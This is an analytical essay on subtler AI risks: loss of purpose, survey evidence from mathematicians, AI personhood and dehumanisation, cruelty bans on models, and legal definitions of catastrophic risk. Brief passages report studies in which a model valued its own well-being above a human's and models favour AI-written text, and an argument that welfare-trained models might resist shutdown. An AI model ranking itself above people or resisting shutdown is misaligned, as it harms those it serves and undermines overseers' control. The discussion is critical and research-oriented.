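The two ideas overlap, but ikigai risk is mainly about losing things to do, whereas existential ennui is about no longer being wanted by other people. The teacher with simulated pupils would escape the first but might suffer severely from the second. Her belief that she was helping someone would be false if the pupils felt nothing. If they were conscious, she would be helping them, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy accept that we would then owe them protection from harm.

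*Varieties of Doom* argues that a single probability of "doom" merges outcomes that are morally very different, some of them less bad than death, and that people transfer the fear of death from one outcome to another. A list of risks that places lost purpose next to extinction invites the same confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is more cautious and marks its entry on i-risks as an optional note.

### Does meaning depend on being needed?

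*Why They Disagree* analysed podcast interviews in which four guests made the same argument about work. They argued that AI displaces workers, perhaps on a massive scale, and that because many people get much of their identity and purpose from work, those who lose it face a crisis that income, leisure and redistribution cannot fully fix. The conclusion depends on whether people can find purpose elsewhere, and the fact that they now find it at work doesn't show that they can't.

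In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher sets aside the question of who would get the money and asks what people would do with their lives. He sees good reasons to welcome the end of work, but he argues that the technology that ended it would probably spread beyond the workplace and could threaten other sources of meaning. Someone who gave up a dull office job to do amateur science might find that AI had already made the discoveries they hoped to make.

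Danaher also helped develop the idea of an "achievement gap", which makes the worry more precise. The size of an achievement depends on the value of the result, how far it came from the person's own actions rather than luck, how much effort it took, and whether they chose to do it. An engineer who designs a car and has robots build it has still achieved a good deal, while a worker who assembles a car designed by an AI has probably achieved less, even if the car is better.

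The usual example is Lee Sedol, who won 18 world titles at the board game Go. He lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, because he could no longer be the best even if he was the best human. Under the four criteria, the example is weaker than it seems, because beating a human champion took as much skill and effort in 2019 as in 2015. Lee lost his place in a ranking, and his despair suggests that this mattered more to him than the achievement did.

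Automation can also create achievements, since a person freed from routine steps may attempt something harder. Whether the gaps outnumber the new opportunities depends on the job and may change as AI improves.

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom takes the worry to its limit by imagining a "solved world" in which technology can do everything people do. Even leisure loses much of its point there, since there is less reason to go running if a pill would make you just as fit. He still thinks that people could live well in such a world, through pleasure, rich experience, activities they enjoy for their own sake, and purposes they give themselves or one another. For example, if your sister wants *you* to sing at her wedding, she gives you a purpose that a machine with a better voice can't fulfill for you. Ziesche discusses the book's connection with i-risk in *IkigAI & AI, Ikigai Risk (IRisk)*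 (2025).

Lex Fridman offered Yampolskiy a simpler reply, pointing out that people still hold chess tournaments and enjoy them even though computers play far better. Yampolskiy answered, "It's an option", and then described giving everybody a private virtual universe.

Chess is good evidence that people can love an activity without being the best at it, but weaker evidence about people who are used to being needed. Patients need surgeons in a way that nobody ever needed chess players, and a surgeon replaced by AI might take little comfort in performing surgery as a competitive game. Chess players can also still find purpose outside chess.

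Friendship is a better example, because few of us choose our friends by ranking them. We want a particular person's company, and someone wittier would not be a replacement. Existential ennui is the fear that we will stop valuing each other this way. Retirement shows that people can live well after their employers stop needing them, but retired people can look back on decades of work, and their neighbours think they have earned the rest. A 22-year-old who had never been useful to anyone would have no such work to look back on and no such approval from neighbours.

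An essay in the New Statesman argues that a society without work would undermine the relationships that make our lives meaningful. Such a society could also strengthen them, since people who work long hours often have little time for their families. The effect depends largely on whether the relationships come from the work itself, as they do between colleagues or between a nurse and a patient.

Anyone who expects a disaster has to assume that many people's sense of purpose depends on being useful or outstanding, and that they can't shift it to another activity before AI becomes good at that one too. Optimists have to assume that people can care about an activity when nobody needs the result, that others will still want to listen, watch and join in, and that somebody will pay for it.

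### Mathematicians in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics may be the best place to find early evidence, because many people do it because they love it and AI has recently become extremely good at it. Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son's generation thrive?* describes First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems. The best systems solved a few in February 2026, six or seven out of ten in June and nine out of ten in October. In September, about 10,000 copies of an OpenAI model worked together for 88 hours and solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

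That month three mathematicians at MIT asked early-career researchers how they felt about AI in math. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. The survey was open from 17 September to 8 October, and nearly everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more open problems.

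Brandenberger and colleagues found it particularly striking that 69.9% of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* and Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* give further figures from the survey's charts.

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower, 9% higher |
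| Getting a permanent academic job | 76% harder, 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it, 31% like it |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less, 10% more |
| AI solving a problem they had worked on | 86 people very unhappy, 6 very happy |
| Whether mathematics will be an interesting and meaningful career in ten years | 59% worried |

The first two rows are about careers. The others are closer to meaning, and the last mentions it, but worrying that a career may lose its meaning in ten years is different from believing it already has. Respondents were not asked whether their lives had a purpose. A student could be much less motivated to prove theorems and still have a strong sense of purpose.

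The career figure is easy to misread because the 70% includes anyone whose estimate fell from 80% to 75%, as well as anyone who had decided to leave. Brandenberger et al. recruited respondents through colleagues, mailing lists and conference chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. They describe the survey as an informal temperature check and ask readers not to generalise from it about what mathematicians believe.

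Young scientists also lose faith in academic careers for other reasons. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) describes a March 2025 survey sent to more than 13,000 doctoral students and postdocs from biomedical laboratories. The US government was cutting science funding at the time. A third of respondents who had thought six months earlier that they were likely to stay in academia no longer thought so. They were recalling their earlier views, which may have distorted the result, and they answered a different question from the mathematicians. Still, the survey shows that career expectations can fall sharply even when the work itself has not become less meaningful.

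Fear of losing a job to AI is also a common reason for changing plans outside mathematics. FE News' *AI early career fears rise* covers a British report in which 13% of students and people early in their careers had changed their plans because of AI, and 34% were considering it. Of those who had changed their plans, 69% said fear of replacement had influenced them.

### What the mathematicians wrote

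The written answers to the MIT survey give more detail about meaning, and they are mixed. One person spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter one. This person now finds such proofs meaningless and works on more conceptual questions. Another was insulted when professors asked them to check AI-generated proofs, because they felt like a "machine checker" and no longer a collaborator. A third used AI to answer questions they cared about and was excited to see the solutions, but missed the struggle.

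Others were untroubled. One respondent had never been in mathematics to push the frontier forward: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another thought it inconsistent to call mathematics beautiful and then leave the field because a machine does it better.

That last argument seems right about the beauty of mathematics but unfair to the people who leave. A proof can be as beautiful as ever even if the pleasure of finding it has gone. The two respondents probably loved different things about the subject, and AI has affected one of those things much more than the other.

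Some answers also show why meaning is hard to separate from money. One person would be extremely excited about AI if jobs and funding were secure, but expects institutions to devalue human understanding and pay fewer people to acquire it. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University quoted in Mint's *Zero-sum game?*, says that shared understanding was always the real product of mathematics and that published theorems were only "residue". If he is right, AI has taken over the less important part, but universities have mostly judged people by their theorems and may not pay them for shared understanding.

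The mood was lighter a few weeks earlier. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at a conference in July. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. Even some who expected AI to surpass humans at every mathematical task argued that this would not change why people might want to do mathematics. The difference in mood could be due to the events of September, or to the reporter's sample, which included prominent professors with secure jobs.

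Among workers in general, AI's effect on motivation seems to depend on whether they see it as a complement to their work or a substitute for it. WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 US citizens in December 2025. Those who saw AI as a complement had increased their effort since its arrival, while those who saw it as a substitute had not. This fits the idea that people lose motivation when a machine can do the whole job. But energetic workers might be more inclined to see AI as a complement, and people can work harder out of fear as well as a sense of purpose.

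### Is "meaning" too vague to be a risk?

Critics of the category can object that its key terms are hard to define. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) calls the meaning that people get from work "an inconsistently defined and used term", which may refer to a sense of purpose, to self-fulfilment or to a direction in life. A job can provide one of these without another, as when a carer knows exactly why the job matters but finds it stifling. *An Integrated Cognitive-Motivational Model of Ikigai (Purpose in Life) in the Workplace* likewise describes ikigai as difficult to translate, define and formalise.

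Philosophers disagree about what makes a life meaningful, and surveying people can't resolve that disagreement. Some think it is enough for a person to care deeply about what they do, while others think the activity must also be worth caring about. A doctor who cares deeply about treating simulated patients might have a meaningful life by the first account but not by the second.

Questionnaires also have difficulties. Ziesche and Yampolskiy recommend the Ikigai-9, a list of nine statements such as "I often feel that I'm happy". They say three of the nine depend on other people, namely those about having an impact on someone, contributing to someone or to society, and being needed.

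Suppose people score each of the nine statements from 1 to 5, and a surgeon gives every statement a 4, for a total of 36. AI then takes over surgery. She has more time and more interests, so she scores 5 on the six personal statements, but only 2 on the three that concern other people. Her total is still 36 (30 + 6), even though her sense of mattering to others has halved. The statements also measure only what people believe, so an AI that convinced her she was saving lives could bring those three scores back up.

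Ziesche and Yampolskiy also suggest some outward signs, including suicide, drug addiction and the number of *hikikomori*, people in Japan and elsewhere who withdraw from society. Suicide and addiction have many causes besides a lack of purpose. Danaher acknowledges in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* that many people see the condition of hikikomori as a serious mental health problem, but he argues that withdrawing from the demands of economic life could be a path to flourishing. He and Ziesche and Yampolskiy might therefore disagree about whether a rise in the number of hikikomori would be a bad sign.

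People also adapt. Ziesche and Yampolskiy rely on this when they defend virtual worlds, saying that humans have often got used to technologies that earlier generations would have found dystopian. They cite an essay by Faggella, the advocate of a "worthy successor". But if people can learn to love a virtual pet, they can presumably also learn to live without a job, so the adaptability that would make virtual worlds work also gives us less reason to think people would need them for long.

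Nobody has said how much meaning people would have to lose for it to be a catastrophe. IAI's *The Japanese philosophy that could save us from AI* suggests that losing ikigai could be even more dangerous than losing jobs. To check that, we would need to know how bad a purposeless life is compared with an unemployed one.

### Replies, and a version that researchers could test

Some of these objections would also apply to concepts already in use. Doctors diagnose depression although they argue about its definition, and governments count the poor although every poverty line is partly arbitrary. A vague concept can still have clear cases. If half the adults in a country said they had no reason to live, the difficulty of translating *ikigai* would not be a good reason to dismiss the finding.

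Adaptation isn't always a good sign either. A prisoner may stop missing the sea because he has stopped hoping to see it. People can also find a new purpose and still have lost the old one. A violin maker might take up gardening and enjoy it, but never again make violins, the work that connected her with her teachers. A measure that treated her gardening as cancelling out that loss would be incomplete.

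These replies show that loss of meaning is a real harm that researchers can study, but not that it would be permanent. Anyone who took up chess after 2000 knew from the start that computers were better, and had no earlier status to mourn. People born into a world without jobs might likewise not mourn that machines are better at surgery. For i-risk to be existential, the loss would have to affect generations who had never known anything else, and neither Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition nor the mathematicians' survey gives us a reason to expect that. A catastrophe for the people alive during the change is more plausible.

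A testable claim would specify who loses meaning, by which measure, compared with whom and for how long. For example, researchers might predict that within three years of AI taking over most of the work in an occupation, the share of its members who report having no purpose will rise by at least 10 percentage points more than in similar occupations, and that this gap will persist for five years. The numbers are arbitrary, but researchers could set them in advance and then find that the prediction was wrong.

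They should report the answers about being needed separately, so that an average doesn't hide a case like the surgeon's. They could also ask colleagues and relatives whether they rely on the person, which would help show whether the person is right to feel useful.

Studying mathematics departments could help distinguish a loss of meaning from financial worry, because tenured professors face the same AI systems as their students but with less risk to their salaries. Suppose the share of people who feel they have no purpose rose by 20 percentage points among those on temporary contracts and by 4 points among the tenured. Job insecurity would then probably explain most of the rise in the first group. If the share rose by 20 points in both groups, insecurity would explain much less. The comparison would be imperfect, since professors are older and proved their best theorems before AI was able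 to do so. Researchers would also have to track people who left mathematics, because those whose sense of purpose had declined most might leave first.

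## Whether moral status for AI lowers the status of humans

A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Some people worry that human interests would get less respect if AI systems gained moral status too. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, which Joel Leibo and three colleagues published in October 2025, is a useful test of this worry because it gives the same warning and also recommends granting some AI systems a limited kind of personhood.

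### Personhood in pieces

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society attaches to something it can identify, rather than asking what a person really is. The bundle includes what the person owes to others (responsibilities) and what others owe to the person (rights). A society can assign some of these obligations without the others, much as the law can let someone use a piece of land but not sell it.

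The law can give things responsibilities or protections without requiring them to be conscious. In maritime law, for example, a ship has mainly responsibilities. A court can arrest it and hear a lawsuit against it, which helps when the owners are abroad or hiding behind shell companies. If the owners don't appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. The Whanganui River, which New Zealand made a legal person in 2017, has mainly protections. The local Māori regard it as an ancestor whom they have a duty to look after.

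An AI agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep trading for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, the victims have nobody to sue. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat such an agent like a ship under maritime law and seize its money. One of their proposed bundles of rights and duties, the "Chartered Autonomous Entity", includes rights to own property, make contracts and continue existing, and duties such as transparency, but no right to vote. A family might want a different bundle for an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, mainly to stop anyone from deleting it.

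### From AI persons to lesser humans

The warning about dehumanisation, which means treating or seeing people as less than fully human, takes several forms. If machines have the qualities we associate with persons, these may seem easy to copy and therefore less special. People might also have to prove that they are human so often that passing a biometric scan matters more than being a good friend or artist. Poor people might sell their proof of humanity to AI systems, and others would then doubt whether any poor person was really human. But convincing fakes could cause the last two problems even if nobody regarded AI as a person.

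The argument about personhood itself has four steps:

1. Societies decide who counts as a person, and they can change their minds.
2. They will come to treat some AI systems as persons, in law or in everyday life.
3. As a result, people will see human beings as less special.
4. People who seem less special will get worse treatment.

History supports the first step. Aristotle did not think that women or slaves could take part in a city's political life as persons. The second step has begun on a small scale. Some people in online communities say they are in relationships with AI companions and experience the withdrawal of an old model as a death. Most people seem far from this. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities and considered ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They judged a self-driving Tesla to be as morally responsible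 for harm as a chimpanzee, so they were more willing to blame AI than to protect it.

The third step most needs evidence. Leibo and colleagues suggest it by analogy with groups whom societies have denied personhood, but denying people personhood takes away their protection, whereas extending it to AI can leave everyone else's protection in place. Maritime law, for example, lets a court arrest a ship as if it were a person, and this doesn't seem to have made anyone think less of sailors.

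A better argument starts from their own theory. If personhood is a bundle that societies can take apart, they can take apart the human bundle too. Even if everyone still thought humans were special, a government used to designing separate packages of rights for each kind of AI might do the same for people, perhaps letting the unemployed own property but not vote.

### Do people think less of others after seeing humanlike AI?

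Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024) tested something close to the third step. They expected that people who see a humanlike mind in a machine would see machines and humans as more alike. The machine would seem more human, but the average person would seem less human, because people still think the machine has less of a mind than a person does.

They ran five online experiments and registered their plans in advance. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

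| Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions was 3.04 out of 7 after the dancing and 2.64 after the parkour (*d* = 0.38) |
| 451 | The same two videos, with the robot's abilities described as ordinary or superhuman | With ordinary abilities, the dancing robot increased dehumanisation (*d* = 0.32); with superhuman ones, it reduced it (*d* = −0.37) |
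| 651 | An AI therapist, an AI that diagnoses illness, or a simple survey program | The therapist increased dehumanisation compared with the survey program (*d* = 0.21); the diagnostic AI did not |
| 280 | An article saying that AI understands emotions well, or one saying that it does so badly | 65% chose an Amazon gift card after the first article and 52% after the second, although both groups had read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses |
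| 331 | A virtual assistant that responds to customers' emotional needs, or one that summarises their details | 37% gave a 25-cent bonus to a mental-health fund for service staff in the first group and 50% in the second |

In the last two experiments, participants also rated AI and a person on a scale from 0 (a mindless object) to 100 (a fully developed human). The emotional descriptions raised AI's score by 14 points and lowered the person's by about 6 in one experiment, and raised AI's by about 10 and lowered the person's by about 5 in the other. The person still scored far higher than AI, with 78 to AI's 41 in the first of these experiments.

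People who had watched the dancing robot liked humans in general as much as the others did and wanted power no more, so the changes were not simply hostility. But those who had watched it were somewhat more willing to replace factory workers' meals with shakes and to house workers in tiny capsule rooms. They were not clearly more willing to support the experiment's third policy, tracking workers' every movement.

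The results with the diagnostic AI and the superhuman robot limit this conclusion. Intelligence alone did not make people think less of others. When the robot also had X-ray and infrared vision, seeing it dance made people think more highly of others, perhaps because it no longer seemed to belong in the same category as humans. Giving an AI legal personhood might therefore not lower the status of humans if the AI were obviously unlike us, while a charming AI companion might lower it even without legal rights.

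Some of the behaviour has other possible explanations. An enthusiastic article about AI could make readers warmer towards a technology company such as Amazon. Participants who read that a virtual assistant would handle customers' emotions could reasonably conclude that the human staff needed a mental-health fund less. Several main results also only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so independent replications would be valuable.

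A larger gap is that Kim and McGill changed how much emotion people saw in AI, not what rights it had, and they measured the effects within minutes. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) concludes that, in research on human–robot interaction, support for the danger of dehumanisation is still more conceptual than directly empirical. An Oxford Internet Institute project aims to fill part of the gap by tracking over several months whether using language models changes how people see and value others.

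Some people may be more susceptible than these averages suggest. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) discusses research in which people told to expect a lonely future saw more of a mind in AI. If seeing a mind in AI lowers people's opinion of other humans, lonely people could become less inclined to seek the company they need.

### Which traits still seem human?

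AI could also change people's idea of what makes someone human. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin describe experiments with nearly 5,000 participants. According to Stanford GSB, about 800 people in the main test read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential 20 traits are to being human.

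In Santoro and Monin's study, people who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think AI lacks, such as personality, morality and relationships, but did not give lower ratings to traits that AI shares, such as logic and language. This does not look like a loss of respect for humanity, though Santoro and Monin collected the data before ChatGPT made language models familiar.

In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that people rated agency (the capacity to plan, think and communicate) as less essential for humans, relative to robots, after reading that robots had a great deal of it. In the first experiment, 240 people in China read that robots had a great deal of agency, read that robots had little, or read nothing. They then rated whether such abilities were more essential for robots (1) or for humans (7). The average was 4.65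 in the high-agency group, 5.01 among those who read nothing (*d* = 0.46) and 5.20 in the low-agency group (*d* = 0.59). A second experiment with 350 people suggested that this happens because capable robots make the boundary between humans and machines seem blurred, and people respond by attaching less importance to what the two have in common.

The two teams' findings may not conflict. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans. On the scale Xu and colleagues used, a rating falls if someone decides that planning is essential for robots too, even if they still think it matters just as much for humans.

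Neither team measured how much people value human beings. Still, basing human worth on abilities that machines lack would be risky, because fewer of those abilities remain as AI improves. It would also be unfair to some humans. Someone with advanced dementia may have lost many of their beliefs and much of their personality, but few of us think they matter less. Leibo and colleagues define dignity as a kind of respect that society owes people because they are persons, so people don't have to outperform machines to deserve it.

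### Do language models rank humans lower?

Even if people keep respecting one another, they may hand decisions to AI systems that favour machines. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, borrowed a method from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive equivalent applications under different names. They asked language models to choose between two products, which were in fact the same item described once by a human and once by an AI.

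GPT-4 chose the product with a GPT-4 description 88% of the time under one set of instructions. Human research assistants preferred GPT-4's descriptions only 28% of the time, so quality alone probably doesn't explain GPT-4's preference. The models also favoured AI-written abstracts of scientific papers, but the human assistants chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues, who include Jan Kulveit of the gradual disempowerment paper, found discrimination in the product test but called the result for abstracts inconclusive. They described the human comparison as small and preliminary.

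They later published a larger version, in which five models each wrote descriptions and judged one another's. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated its results from 21,828 valid choices and confirmed the main finding. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. But models barely favoured their own text over that of other models. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. An advantage of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data.

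The order of the options also strongly affected the models' choices. In the typical run for which Żatuchin had the relevant records, order decided the choice for about 40% of items. Because each pair appeared in both orders, this effect mostly pulled the results towards 50% and may have hidden some of the preference for AI text.

This is good evidence that models favor the way models write, but weaker evidence of bias against humans, because nobody told the models who had written each text and a seller could gain the advantage by having a chatbot write the advertisement. People who do their own writing lose out. That could still be a serious harm if they can't afford good AI, and Laurito and colleagues compare the cost of access to a tax on taking part in the market.

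Models also seem to favour AI as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that when models recommended AI in advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups, they usually ranked it first. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. This bias could steer students and money towards the AI industry, but it does not necessarily mean that models would treat AI systems as mattering more than people.

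In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, then used the choices to calculate how much each model valued each outcome. They reported cases in which models valued AI above people, including one in which GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

That result is alarming if the scores predict how a model would allocate hospital beds or loans. But the questions were hypothetical and allowed only two answers, so a model with no view still had to pick one. A better test would give models realistic decisions, let them decline to choose, and check whether small changes in wording reverse the ranking. The models in these studies are also much older than the best ones in use at the end of 2026, so researchers would need to repeat the tests on current systems.

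### The cruelty ban and its critics

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would prohibit "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the rule, which took effect on 12 November, covers only extreme cases, so users can still lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer.

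Suleyman later went further, in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). He calls protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous" because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This argument is about power rather than human dignity, because a model might resist being switched off even if everyone still thought humans mattered most.

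His argument also applies more to training than to a rule for users. A company can ban cruelty toward its models without teaching them that they have interests to defend. Models may still pick up that idea, since they learn from public text that includes news about such rules, but developers could test whether exposure to this news makes them less obedient.

The ban could be justified even if Suleyman is right that AI feels nothing. Leibo and colleagues recall Kant's view that we should treat animals well because cruelty to them could make us cruel to people, or set a bad example to children. Regularly tormenting a chatbot that pleads convincingly could have the same effects.

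The experiments on humanlike AI suggest that protecting AI because it might suffer has an opposite effect, encouraging people to see a mind in it and therefore to think less of humans. Researchers could compare the two effects by telling one group of users that a ban exists because AI might suffer, telling a second that it exists to discourage bad habits, and giving a third no ban. Some months later, they could measure how each group treats other people.

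Leibo and colleagues are wary of welfare rules for another reason. Developers decide how needy and affectionate an AI seems and can profit from customers' attachment to it, while families and courts deal with the resulting disputes. Leibo and colleagues would therefore judge any welfare rule by whether it reduces conflict between people, and would combine it with restrictions on manipulation.

The restrictions make sense whether or not AI has inner experience. But if AI can suffer, reducing human conflict is a poor test, because a society could keep the peace by agreeing to ignore that suffering. Slave owners who agreed among themselves about slavery had little conflict to resolve. Leibo and colleagues also reject any moral theory that declares most people immoral, which would have ruled out an early abolitionist's view in a slave-owning society. Leibo and colleagues can reply that people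 may criticise norms for their consequences, but they would then have to say whose suffering counts, which is the question they hoped to avoid.

This is why "defending humanity" could become an excuse for not examining whether AI can suffer. People rightly appeal to dignity to end an argument about using human beings as mere tools. But if they also claim that any protection for AI insults human dignity, they dismiss the question of whether AI can suffer before anyone has looked at the evidence. Someone can take that possibility seriously without thinking that AI is morally superior to humans or that favouring humans is always speciesist.

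The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they could do. If AI feels nothing, a ban on extreme cruelty toward it would harm users very little. If AI can suffer and nobody protects it, companies could cause suffering in millions of copies at once. This difference is a good reason to take precautions that burden people little, but a much weaker reason to give AI systems property or power, which people might be unable to take back.

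### Is moral concern a fixed quantity?

The fear that concern for AI must come at humans' expense assumes that people have only so much concern to give. Research on attitudes to animals gives some reason to doubt this, because raising the status of animals seems to have helped a group of humans. *Exploring the roots of dehumanization* (Costello and Hodson, 2010) found that emphasising how similar animals are to humans led people to see immigrants as more human.

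The result for animals may not carry over to AI. Prejudiced people often compare immigrants to animals, and the comparison is less insulting if animals have a higher status. Kim and McGill found the opposite effect on attitudes to people in general and to service workers when AI seemed more human. Whether concern spreads or shrinks probably depends on the comparison people have in mind, so neither finding supports a general law.

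Even generous people have limited time and can't be in two places at once. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* cites American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who gave names and promotions to their unit's robots, mourned them when they were destroyed, and sometimes risked their lives to protect them. The soldiers knew that the robots couldn't suffer. A soldier could have died saving a robot even if none of them thought any less of one another.

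Other things that come with personhood are inherently limited. Suppose a town of 10,000 people gives the vote to 90,000 copies of an AI system. The residents would then cast only 10% of the votes, even if everyone respected them as much as before. Property and computing power can also run short. But a rule against tormenting the copies would not take votes or land away from anyone.

Granting the rights and duties of personhood separately therefore helps with the problem that Leibo and colleagues raise, and they say explicitly that personhood for AI need not mean equality with people. Societies can protect AI from cruelty, or make it pay for damage, without letting it outvote humans. A critic could answer that small concessions tend to grow, and Leibo and colleagues accept that people who love their AI companions may press for more rights. But children have long had many protections and no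 vote, so a limited status can last when people see a good reason for the limit.

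## Official definitions and public statements

The main laws on advanced AI define the risks they cover in terms of deaths, property damage and dangerous abilities. People's loss of power, usefulness and standing appears mostly in non-binding documents, and companies are much more likely to act on a risk if a law requires them to.

### California's "single incident"

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It covers developers of "frontier" models, whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI laws, gives the definition. The risk must be foreseeable and must meet three conditions:

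1. The developer's work on the model would "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
2. The harm would come from "a single incident".
3. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

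Under California's SB 53, a risk must involve both the casualties and one of the listed actions by the model, because the actions describe the incident that causes the harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualties and the actions as if any one of them were enough.

A gradual loss of human relevance fails all three conditions. If AI replaced 100,000 clerks and translators who each earned $50,000 a year, they would lose $5 billion a year, five times the $1 billion threshold. But wages that people hoped to earn are not normally their property, thousands of employers' decisions over a decade are not one incident, and the AI would have done what its users wanted. A model that escaped its developer and stole $1.1 billion from pension funds in one night would meet all three conditions.

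Even deaths may not count under the law. Thirty hospitals could rely on one model to check doses until their staff forget how to do it, and 60 patients could die when the model fails one night. More than 50 people would have died in one incident, but the model would only have stopped working, which is not on the law's list. If another AI system had caused the failure through an unsupervised cyberattack, the deaths would count. The law would treat the attack as the danger, and the lost skills would only explain why so many people died.

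The "single incident" requirement probably applies to deaths as well as property damage. A lawyer might argue that it covers only property damage, because the phrase directly follows the words about property, and that deaths spread over time could therefore count. But the list of actions comes after the same phrase, so on that reading the list wouldn't apply to deaths either, and the law would cover any 51 deaths to which a frontier model materially contributed. The legislature probably did not intend anything so broad, because its findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

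The definition also leaves out any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". If a federal agency legally let AI decide who receives benefits, and officials gradually stopped understanding the decisions, this would not be a catastrophic risk under California's definition, even though the result could closely resemble what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

This is unlikely to change by itself. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but its review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

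### New York after the amendment

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) with a different threshold, which defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

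The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the earlier text and adopts California's definition almost word for word. This halves the number of deaths required, which does not affect whether the definition covers a loss that kills nobody.

New York also specifies that a fall in the value of shares does not count as lost property. If AI made every publishing company worthless, the owners might lose billions, but those losses would not count toward the threshold.

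Another clause lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. That argument could be difficult to make about a stolen pension fund, but it would be easy to make about a slow loss of jobs and influence, because the developer could point to employers, customers, rival companies and the tax system, and be partly right about each. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier bill had a stricter test of causation, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

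New York's law is more open to revision than California's. From 2028, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must report every year on critical safety incidents and relevant developments, and may recommend changes to any part of the law. The office could propose a definition that includes slow harms, but only the legislature could adopt it. The federal government might also oppose such a change. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House executive order that seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding.

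### The European code's open list

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but following its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, posted on a Future of Life Institute website, sets no minimum number of deaths.

Companies that sign the code must always assess four specified risks. Of these, loss of control sounds closest to disempowerment, but the code defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The residents of a town with an AI administration might be able to switch it off at any time but never dare to, because nobody there knows how to run the waterworks without it. Under the code's definition, they would still have control of the model despite having very little control of the town.

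The code also has a process for adding risks, which starts with a company listing its model's risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples it must draw on include public mental health, economic security, democratic processes, "concentration of power" and "non-human welfare", but not the standing of human beings. A company could still list risks to human dignity under fundamental rights, since the first article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects dignity.

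The company then decides which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread at scale, and mass displacement would probably meet both conditions. The risk must also be "specific to high-impact capabilities", meaning the abilities of the most advanced models, and this is much harder to show. If employers replace their staff with a cheap two-year-old model, the danger comes from how many people use it. This last condition would be easier to meet if only the newest models could replace managers and judges.

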